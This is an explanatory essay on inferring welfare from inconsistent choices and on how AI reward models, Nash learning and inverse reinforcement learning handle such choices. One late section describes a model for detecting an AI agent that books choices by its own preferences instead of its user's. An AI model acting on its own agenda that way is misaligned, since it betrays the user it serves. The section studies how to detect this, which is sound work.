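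Sugden replies that a person's sense of what matters to her may depend on the context as much as her choice of snack does. If so, her desires are not a fixed starting point either. An analyst could then leave more pairs unranked, but still rank one option above another if it is better on everything she cares about in any of these contexts.

### Latent preference as a useful construct

An analyst can also use a consistent preference as a model without claiming that it exists in anyone's mind. Infante and colleagues discuss a method by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, but the answers violate expected utility theory. The method fits a version of prospect theory to these answers, in which people can weight probabilities unevenly and dislike losses more than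 they like equal gains. It then removes both effects, leaving an expected utility function.

Infante and colleagues object to calling the removed effects "errors", because the survey states the probabilities, and a patient who reads that a treatment has a 1% risk presumably believes it. But they accept the calculation as a way of "regularising" untidy data so that the doctor can use a convenient model. They compare this to using a model of unemployment in which every job seeker has one home. The economist has to assign a single address to people who have two homes or none, but would not claim to have discovered where they really live.

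*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends a stronger version of purification by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how a person reasons, while structural rationality concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An economist can use structural rationality to describe a coherent version of someone's preferences without supposing that an inner agent produced it. This answers the objection about psychology, but conflicting attitudes can be made coherent in more than one way.

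A model can fit all of a person's choices without settling what makes her better off. In an example from Bernheim, two economists agree on the formula that predicts her choices, but one thinks she takes the most noticeable option that is good enough, and the other thinks she takes the best option that is noticeable enough.

### Does satisfying a preference make someone better off?

Hausman objects to the second half of the original assumption. In a 2012 book that Infante and colleagues discuss at length, he defines a preference as a comparison that takes account of everything the person thinks relevant, much of which may have nothing to do with her own welfare. A woman may prefer, with full information and after careful thought, to give a kidney to a stranger even though she expects to be worse off.

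False beliefs and psychological distortions can also lead people to prefer things that are worse for them. Hausman concludes that well-being does not consist in satisfying preferences, even informed and rational ones. In his view, preferences are only evidence of what is good for people, and this evidence is good when people are well informed, free of distortions and thinking of their own interests. When these conditions fail, he recommends purifying the preferences or trying to measure the benefits directly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they attack.

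In *Which choices merit deference?*, Ferreira asks which choices are the best evidence of what is good for people by their own judgement, and sets aside what welfare really is. The main example comes from an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen. Of the people who chose a healthy snack a week in advance, between 62% and 82% switched to an unhealthy one when the time came, depending on how hungry they were at each choice. Suppose Norah switches from an apple to a chocolate bar.

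| Choices that count | Which snack is better for Norah? |
|---|---|
| Those that stay the same in every context | No ranking |
| Those she made after careful thought | The apple, if only the early choice qualifies |
| Those she would now want herself to repeat | The chocolate bar, if she would repeat only the later choice |

Ferreira favours the last standard and calls choices that meet it "confirmed". It allows for changes of mind. If Norah used to order pork chops but has since become concerned about animal suffering, she can disown her old orders, and they will no longer count against the vegetarian dish. The standard can also discount consistent behaviour. A smoker who always accepts a cigarette but wants to quit has not confirmed those choices, so an observer should not conclude that smoking is better for her.

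People often do something other than what they would want themselves to do. Benjamin and co-authors gave 929 people hypothetical choices, such as between a job with more sleep and one with more pay. In 28% of 7,302 cases, the person expected to choose a different option from the one she would want herself to choose. But people's judgements about what they would want themselves to choose may also depend on context. Norah might confirm the chocolate bar when she is hungry and the apple after lunch. Ferreira accepts that confirmed choices are fallible evidence and that the way researchers ask the question matters.

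Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, trace such disagreements to a conflict of values. They illustrate this with an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one group, 72% of participants chose a programme described as certain to save 200 people over a gamble with the same average result. When another group read that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22% chose it.

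Suppose one person's choices switched in this way. If her choice under each wording shows what is better for her under that wording, her welfare ranking changes with the wording. If her welfare cannot depend on the wording, at least one of her choices does not show what is better for her. While economists assumed that choices were consistent, they did not have to decide between these principles, because both gave the same answer.

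### A cycle that survives reflection

Suppose the person in the example looks at all four of her choices, understands transitivity, has no false beliefs about the options, and chooses as before. Such people may exist. In the revision experiments of Herweg and colleagues (2026), some participants rejected transitivity and kept violating it, though tiredness could explain part of this.

An analyst who wants to purify the chooser's preferences has no remaining evidence of a mistake. Treating transitivity as a requirement of rationality would not show which choice to change. Hausman thinks that transitivity follows from the meaning of "more valuable, all things considered". On that view, the chooser's three pairwise choices cannot all express such judgements. But Hausman does not require people to rank every pair, so the chooser may have no overall ranking.

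Under Bernheim's standard, all four choices count because the chooser misunderstood nothing. Option a is then better for her than b, and b is better than c, but a and c remain unranked. Ferreira's standard gives the same result if she confirms all four choices. If she confirms only the three choices she made between pairs of options, the welfare ranking is itself a cycle, with no best option.

Thoma's defence of Bernheim is less convincing here. If a served her desires better than b on every reasonable weighing, and b served them better than c, then a would also serve them better than c on every one, and no reasonable weighing could explain her choice of c over a. Suppose the tenant choosing among flats thinks about rent when comparing a and b, size when comparing b and c, and distance when comparing a and c. She will choose a over b every time, although b is larger. Her choice is unambiguous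 only because she always thinks about rent when comparing that pair. If all three ways of weighing her desires are reasonable, we should leave all three pairs unranked.

Sugden would not try to correct her cycle and would value her having all three options. That does not help a doctor who must choose between treatments a and c while she is unconscious. The doctor could regularise her choices into the ranking a, b, c and give her a, but could not claim she was wrong to choose c. Bernheim's approach would permit either treatment. If Hausman is right that preferences are only evidence of welfare, the doctor can also look for other evidence, such as which treatment would leave her in less pain.

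## What happens when AI systems learn from inconsistent human choices?

AI companies train chatbots partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. In the usual method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these choices to infer a score for every possible answer, then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. These scores are a utility function, and the method produces one whether or not the choices are consistent.

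### Fitting one score to each answer

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and produces a number, the reward. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that someone chooses a over b depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a response whose reward is 1.39 higher than the other's has an 80% chance. Training adjusts the network until its rewards make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Direct preference optimization, a popular variant, trains the chatbot without a separate reward model but uses the same formula.

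The formula allows a person to sometimes choose the answer with the lower reward. But the answer with the higher reward must win more than half the time, so the majority choices can never form a cycle. The formula also restricts the sizes of the majorities, because the log-odds of a choice, ln(P / (1 − P)), equal the difference in reward and so add up along a chain. If a beats b 60% of the time and b beats c 60% of the time, a must beat c about 69% of the time. If a instead beats c 90% of the time, no rewards fit exactly, even though the majorities form a ranking. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that some set of rewards fits exactly when the log-odds around every loop of comparisons sum to zero.

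Suppose the person in the example data answers each pairwise question many times, and chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, each 80% of the time. The log-odds around the loop sum to 4.16 instead of zero, so no set of rewards fits these choices exactly, but the fitting procedure still produces one.

With only three options, the best fit predicts each option's actual total number of wins. If the person compares each pair 100 times, every option wins 80 comparisons against one rival and 20 against the other, or 100 out of 200. Equal rewards also predict 100 wins for each option, so the fitted model represents her as indifferent among the three, although she has a clear preference in every pair.

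Now suppose the developers ask about a and b 300 times, and about the other pairs 100 times each. Option a wins 240 + 20 = 260 of its 400 comparisons, b wins 60 + 80 = 140 of 400, and c wins 100 of 200. The best fit puts c halfway between the other two. If each step is s, a's wins require

300 / (1 + e^−2s) + 100 / (1 + e^−s) = 260

which gives s ≈ 0.355.

| Pair compared 300 times | r(a) | r(b) | r(c) | Fitted order | Majorities it contradicts |
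|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | all equal | – |
| a and b | 0.355 | −0.355 | 0 | a, c, b | b over c, c over a |
| b and c | 0 | 0.355 | −0.355 | b, a, c | a over b, c over a |
| a and c | −0.355 | 0 | 0.355 | c, b, a | a over b, b over c |

She behaves the same way in every row. In the second row, the model predicts that she will choose a over c 59% of the time, but she does so only 20% of the time. A chatbot trained on these rewards would learn to give her a. The swaps index had the same weakness, because its best-fitting ordering also depended on how often the person faced each menu.

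Collecting more data in the same proportions would not change the rewards. It can even make a wrong order more likely, because a small sample sometimes produces the right one by luck. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a simulation of two groups of voters with different preferences. As the number of comparisons per pair rose from 5 to 2,000, the share of runs in which the Bradley–Terry fit contradicted the majority ranking rose to 100%. The fit also came to contradict a preference that every voter shared.

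### Misranking without a cycle

A reward model can rank the wrong answer first even when the majority picks the better answer in every pair. Suppose a medical question has three answers: A is correct, B leaves out a minor point, and C contains a dangerous error. B and C are worded alike, so people comparing them easily notice the error. A is laid out so differently that people comparing it with C mostly judge the style.

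| Comparison, 100 votes each | Votes for the better answer |
|---|---|
| A against B | 51 |
| A against C | 55 |
| B against C | 95 |

A wins both of its comparisons, but B has more total votes, 144 to 106. When every pair gets the same number of votes, the fitted rewards rank the options by total votes, so B comes first. *Differential Voting* (2026) explains that the Bradley–Terry fit follows the majority on a single pair but behaves like a Borda count across a whole set of pairs. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* derives a similar result for direct preference optimization and warns that oversampling some kinds of answer, such as long ones, changes the voting rule.

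Xing attributes such errors to limited attention. A vote may be close because two answers are about equally good, or because the difference between them is large but hard to see. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a vote for one answer depend on the real difference multiplied by how much of it people notice, plus any bias towards one answer. Votes alone can't separate these three factors. If people notice half as much, a developer needs about four times as many votes to learn which answer is better. Other measurements, such as response times, can help. In a separate set of perceptual judgements, Xing found that response times carried information about the size of a difference that single choices did not.

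### How badly does one score fit real votes?

The largest public record of such choices comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. Its leaderboard gives each model one Bradley–Terry score. Xing analysed votes from the site and found that they differed from what any set of single scores would predict by more than sampling noise could explain.

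Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, measured these departures in 1.8 million votes on 129 models. The scores were least accurate for votes between closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. The table shows how much more lopsided votes were between closely related models than between unrelated ones, measured by the log-odds for a given difference in score.

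| Relationship | Decisiveness |
|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 times |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 times |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 times |

A factor of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. A likely explanation is that near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so people judge them on the few details that differ. If near-copies were simply harder to tell apart, Xing's account would suggest the opposite effect.

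These failures hardly affect the ranking. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for family relationships, no model moved by more than three places. They also tested several more flexible models, including a general preference model, which can represent cycles. These improved predictions of new votes by at most 0.02%, and did worse than a single score per model on pairs of models missing from the training data. So the departures from a single score are real, but they mostly affect the size of majorities, and very little of the data's structure looks like a stable cycle between models.

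However, an average over many prompts could hide cycles among particular answers. Bakshi and colleagues caution that a reward model scores an answer to a given prompt, whereas the leaderboard scores a model across all prompts. Arena data also can't show whether any individual has cyclic preferences. Each prompt receives one vote on two answers, so nobody compares every pair among three answers to the same prompt. A group cycle could come from people with different but consistent rankings, just as the supervisor's cycle came from consistent rankings on different days.

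AI judges are easier to test this way, and developers often use them in place of people. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested AI judges on long answers for transitivity and for biases towards an answer's position or length. It also found them vulnerable to deliberate changes that kept an answer's meaning.

Bakshi and colleagues also used AI judges to test for menu effects. The Bradley–Terry formula extends to larger menus through Luce's rule, which makes the chance of choosing an option proportional to a fixed value for it. Adding an option then never changes the relative odds of the others. If a traveller takes a car half the time and a red bus half the time, the rule predicts that adding an identical blue bus will reduce the car's share to a third. More plausibly, the car would keep its half and the two buses would split the rest. The AI judges' choices shifted slightly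 in this second way. Adding a near-copy of an answer raised the odds of choosing a competing answer over the original by about 10%, compared with adding an unrelated answer of similar quality. But when Bakshi and colleagues compared choices within the same prompt, the effect shrank to about 3% and was no longer statistically clear.

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, observe that researchers rarely check the assumption behind these scores, although violations are common. Finding no violation may also mean little, because the standard tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so a small experiment will usually pass. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead assumes that weak stochastic transitivity fails and tests whether the data rule this out. Suppose people compare three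 pairs 100 times each, and 60 of the 100 choices in every pair agree with the ranking a, b, c. Toyoda's statistic is then about 4.0, just short of the 4.23 needed for significance at the 5% level. By this standard, many experiments with 20 choices per pair would be too small to show that someone's preferences are transitive.

Some developers keep the single score and clean the data instead. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) accepts that human preferences are often intransitive, but looks for clusters of conflicting labels before they can dominate training. It then uses a Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation to the remaining preferences. Adding AI labelling to human labelling raised agreement with human judgements from 81% to 93% on objective questions and from 76% to 84% on subjective ones. Filtering makes sense when a question has one correct answer, but on matters of taste it assumes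 that cyclic preferences are mistakes, which they may not be.

### Learning a preference for each pair

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) replace the single score with a network that takes a prompt and two answers and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first answer. This network can represent a cycle. It is also much less sensitive to which pairs the developers ask about, since collecting 300 comparisons of a and b instead of 100 only makes the 80% estimate more precise.

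To decide which answer to give, Munos and colleagues set up a game between two policies. A policy is a rule that gives each answer some probability, and it wins when the person prefers its answer. They look for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the 80% cycle, always giving a is a poor policy, because always giving c beats it 80% of the time. The equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time. Against a, this mixture wins

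1/3 × 50% + 1/3 × 20% + 1/3 × 80% = 50%

The three terms are for drawing a, b and c. The calculation is the same against b and c, so nothing beats the mixture.

Munos and colleagues argue that a mixture can also represent a divided population better. In their example, each group cares about only one comparison and is indifferent about the others.

| Group | Share of people | Preference |
|---|---|---|
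| 1 | 30% | answer 2 over answer 1 |
| 2 | 35% | answer 1 over answer 3 |
| 3 | 35% | answer 3 over answer 2 |

A chatbot that maximises a Bradley–Terry reward would always give answer 1. If the first group grew to slightly more than a third and the other two stayed equal, the chatbot would switch to always giving answer 2. In the equilibrium, answers 1 and 2 each appear 35% of the time and answer 3 appears 30% of the time, and these shares change gradually as the group sizes change.

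Like the lottery in skew-symmetric utility theory, the mixture does not identify a best answer. Whatever the chatbot draws, the person with the 80% cycle would choose another answer over it 80% of the time. She may also get different answers to the same question on different days, which matters if she is asking about a dose of medicine. The equilibrium also doesn't measure whether the answers are good, because it only compares policies with one another, and a policy wins half its games against itself even if every available answer is terrible.

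In practice, developers can't solve the game by listing every answer. Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, a method that improves a chatbot in small steps. Each step compares the chatbot's answers with answers from a blend of its current and original versions, then makes the winning answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. In a text-summarising test judged by another AI model, versions of Nash-MD won between 28% and 60% of comparisons with a chatbot trained on a reward model, depending on the blend. Munos and colleagues say the experiment was not meant to show which approach is better, since the two relied on different learned models. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same game to diffusion models.

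Comparing many answers is slow if a network must process every pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduces a general preference model that gives each answer a list of numbers instead of a single reward, and computes preferences from those lists. In the simplest version, each answer is a point on a circle, and an answer beats any other that lies less than half a turn ahead of it. Three answers spaced evenly around the circle then form a cycle in which each beats the next.

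But no point on the circle can beat all three, so this version cannot represent a fourth answer that is better than everything in the cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that adding dimensions solves this problem for some cycles but never for all. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary reward to the cyclic part, so a fourth answer can beat all three if its reward is high enough. They compared the three kinds of model on RewardBench 2, a test of whether a model can pick out good answers.

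| Network | Bradley–Terry | General preference model (better version) | Hybrid (better version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The hybrid did slightly better in both cases, but these scores are not evidence that people's preferences contain cycles, because a model can score perfectly on such a test by giving good answers high rewards and bad ones low rewards. Huang and colleagues also tested cycles directly, but they constructed those cycles from ratings of different qualities.

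The case for a pairwise model is stronger when cycles come from disagreement between people. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) assumes that each person's preferences are transitive, and finds that the chance of a cycle in the group's majority preferences still approaches 100% as the number of possible answers grows. That result depends on the paper's assumptions about how rankings vary between people. Flexible models gained almost nothing on the Arena votes, which suggests that such cycles have little effect on comparisons between whole AI models.

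### Modelling human error

Bradley–Terry models and Nash learning both assume that people's majority choices reflect what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, can allow for some of those choices being mistakes. Early versions assumed that people pursue their goals with at most random errors, but Muehlhauser and Helm had suggested that the errors might be systematic. In 2016, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman included two sources of systematic error in the inference, false beliefs and a tendency to give in to nearby temptations.

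Their examples involved people walking to places to eat. Suppose a woman assigns a value of 14 to a meal at a vegetarian café and 6 to a doughnut, but divides each value by one plus the number of minutes she must wait. The café is five minutes away, and the route passes a doughnut shop after three minutes. Another doughnut shop is two minutes away in the other direction.

| Where she is | Café | Doughnut shop on the route | Other doughnut shop |
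|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 14/6 = 2.3 | 6/4 = 1.5 | 6/3 = 2 |
| Outside the shop on the route | 14/3 = 4.7 | 6/1 = 6 | – |

Suppose a woman sets out for a café but buys a doughnut on the way, even though another doughnut shop was nearer her home. An observer who assumed only random errors would probably conclude that she prefers doughnuts, but that wouldn't explain why she didn't go to the nearer shop. An observer who allows for temptation can explain her whole route, and infers that she values the café more. Evans and his co-authors used Bayesian inference to estimate preferences and biases together from such routes. They also showed the same kinds of behaviour to volunteers. In line with the model's inferences, the volunteers explained the behaviour by systematic errors and took those errors into account when judging what the person wanted.

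The weakness of this method is that somebody has to list the errors in advance. In 2019, Rohin Shah and co-authors tried to learn them from data. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people with various biases planned routes through small grid worlds, while inferring those people's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors, so the system also needed either some tasks where the goals were known or an initial assumption that people plan nearly optimally. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network planned so imprecisely that it lost more accuracy than it gained. Shah and his co-authors recommended combining learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

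Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found in 2021 that errors can be useful to an observer who models them correctly. The Bradley–Terry formula illustrates why. A person who never errs always chooses a over b, which reveals only that she prefers a. If she chooses a 80% of the time against b and 60% against c, her errors also reveal that b is further below a in utility than c is. If the observer models the errors incorrectly, the same information becomes misleading.

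### AI agents that choose for someone

Some AI agents now make the final choice for a user, such as which flight to book. In *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, Suleymanov (2026) asks how an analyst could tell from an agent's choices whether it follows the user's preferences or its own. In Suleymanov's model, the agent follows the user's preferences with probability α and its own otherwise. In both cases, it chooses by Luce's rule.

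Suppose the user values flights a, b and c at 6, 3 and 1, the agent values them at 1, 1 and 8, and α is one half.

| Menu | User's chances for a, b, c | Agent's own chances | Observed chances | Odds of a against b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 67%, 33%, – | 50%, 50%, – | 58%, 42%, – | 1.4 |
| {a, b, c} | 60%, 30%, 10% | 10%, 10%, 80% | 35%, 20%, 45% | 1.75 |

Under Luce's rule, the odds of choosing a over b would be the same on both menus. Here the odds change, which shows that two different sets of preferences affect the agent's choices. If the analyst also knows how the user chooses, she can find α by varying the share of the user's choices she subtracts from the agent's until the remainder follows Luce's rule. In this example, that happens only when α is one half. If she sees only the agent's choices, she needs at least four options, and can usually recover both sets of preferences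 but can't tell which belongs to the user.

The method requires the user's choices to follow Luce's rule. Suleymanov argues that this is a minor restriction in a laboratory, where the experimenter can invent a user who follows the rule. Real users may not follow it. The person in the example data, for instance, chooses c from {a, c} but a from {a, b, c}. An agent that copied her faithfully would also change its odds of choosing a over c when b was added, and an analyst who saw only the agent's choices could mistake her inconsistency for the agent's own agenda.

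### Should preferences be the target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that better inference would not be enough, because preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. It objects to four common assumptions: that people approximately maximise a utility function, that rationality requires maximising expected utility, that a system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system serving many people should satisfy some combination of their preferences.

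Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people often have values they cannot weigh against each other on one scale, and that they construct a preference from their reasons and values when they have to choose. A utility function assigns each outcome a single number, which records the resulting preference but not the reasons for it. The researchers suggest representations that can leave some outcomes unranked against each other, such as a list of separate scores or a range of possible utilities. They accept reward models for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale.

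One proposal for broader tasks is that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. For example, a general assistant should do what a good assistant would do, which may differ from what its user last expressed a preference for. This avoids having to decide which of someone's conflicting preferences is the real one.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add that AI systems can change the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. If a video site infers that a user is mildly interested in a singer and recommends more of the singer's songs, the user may become a devoted fan, whose later choices will seem to confirm the original inference. Kanwal and Tran want designers to control how a system influences people's preferences over time, and to favor influences that people endorse on reflection.

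A defender of preferences can reply that negotiated standards bring the same problems back. The negotiators also have to choose between alternatives, and their majority votes can form a cycle, as the tenant's three criteria did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour agreement over adding up votes, but a divided group may not reach agreement. A standard also cannot replace knowledge of what the user wants. A good assistant booking a flight still has to work out whether the traveller cares more about price or journey time.

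This reply is strongest for everyday requests, where little matters besides what the user wants. But an assistant can rely on its role to decide what to do when the user's preferences give no answer. Suppose the diner who chose among the fish pie and the two curries asks an assistant to order her lunch, and only the pie and the expensive curry are left. A system built to maximise her utility needs to rank the two, and the methods in this field produce different rankings. A good assistant could order the curry, because she chose it the last time she had this menu, or ask her.
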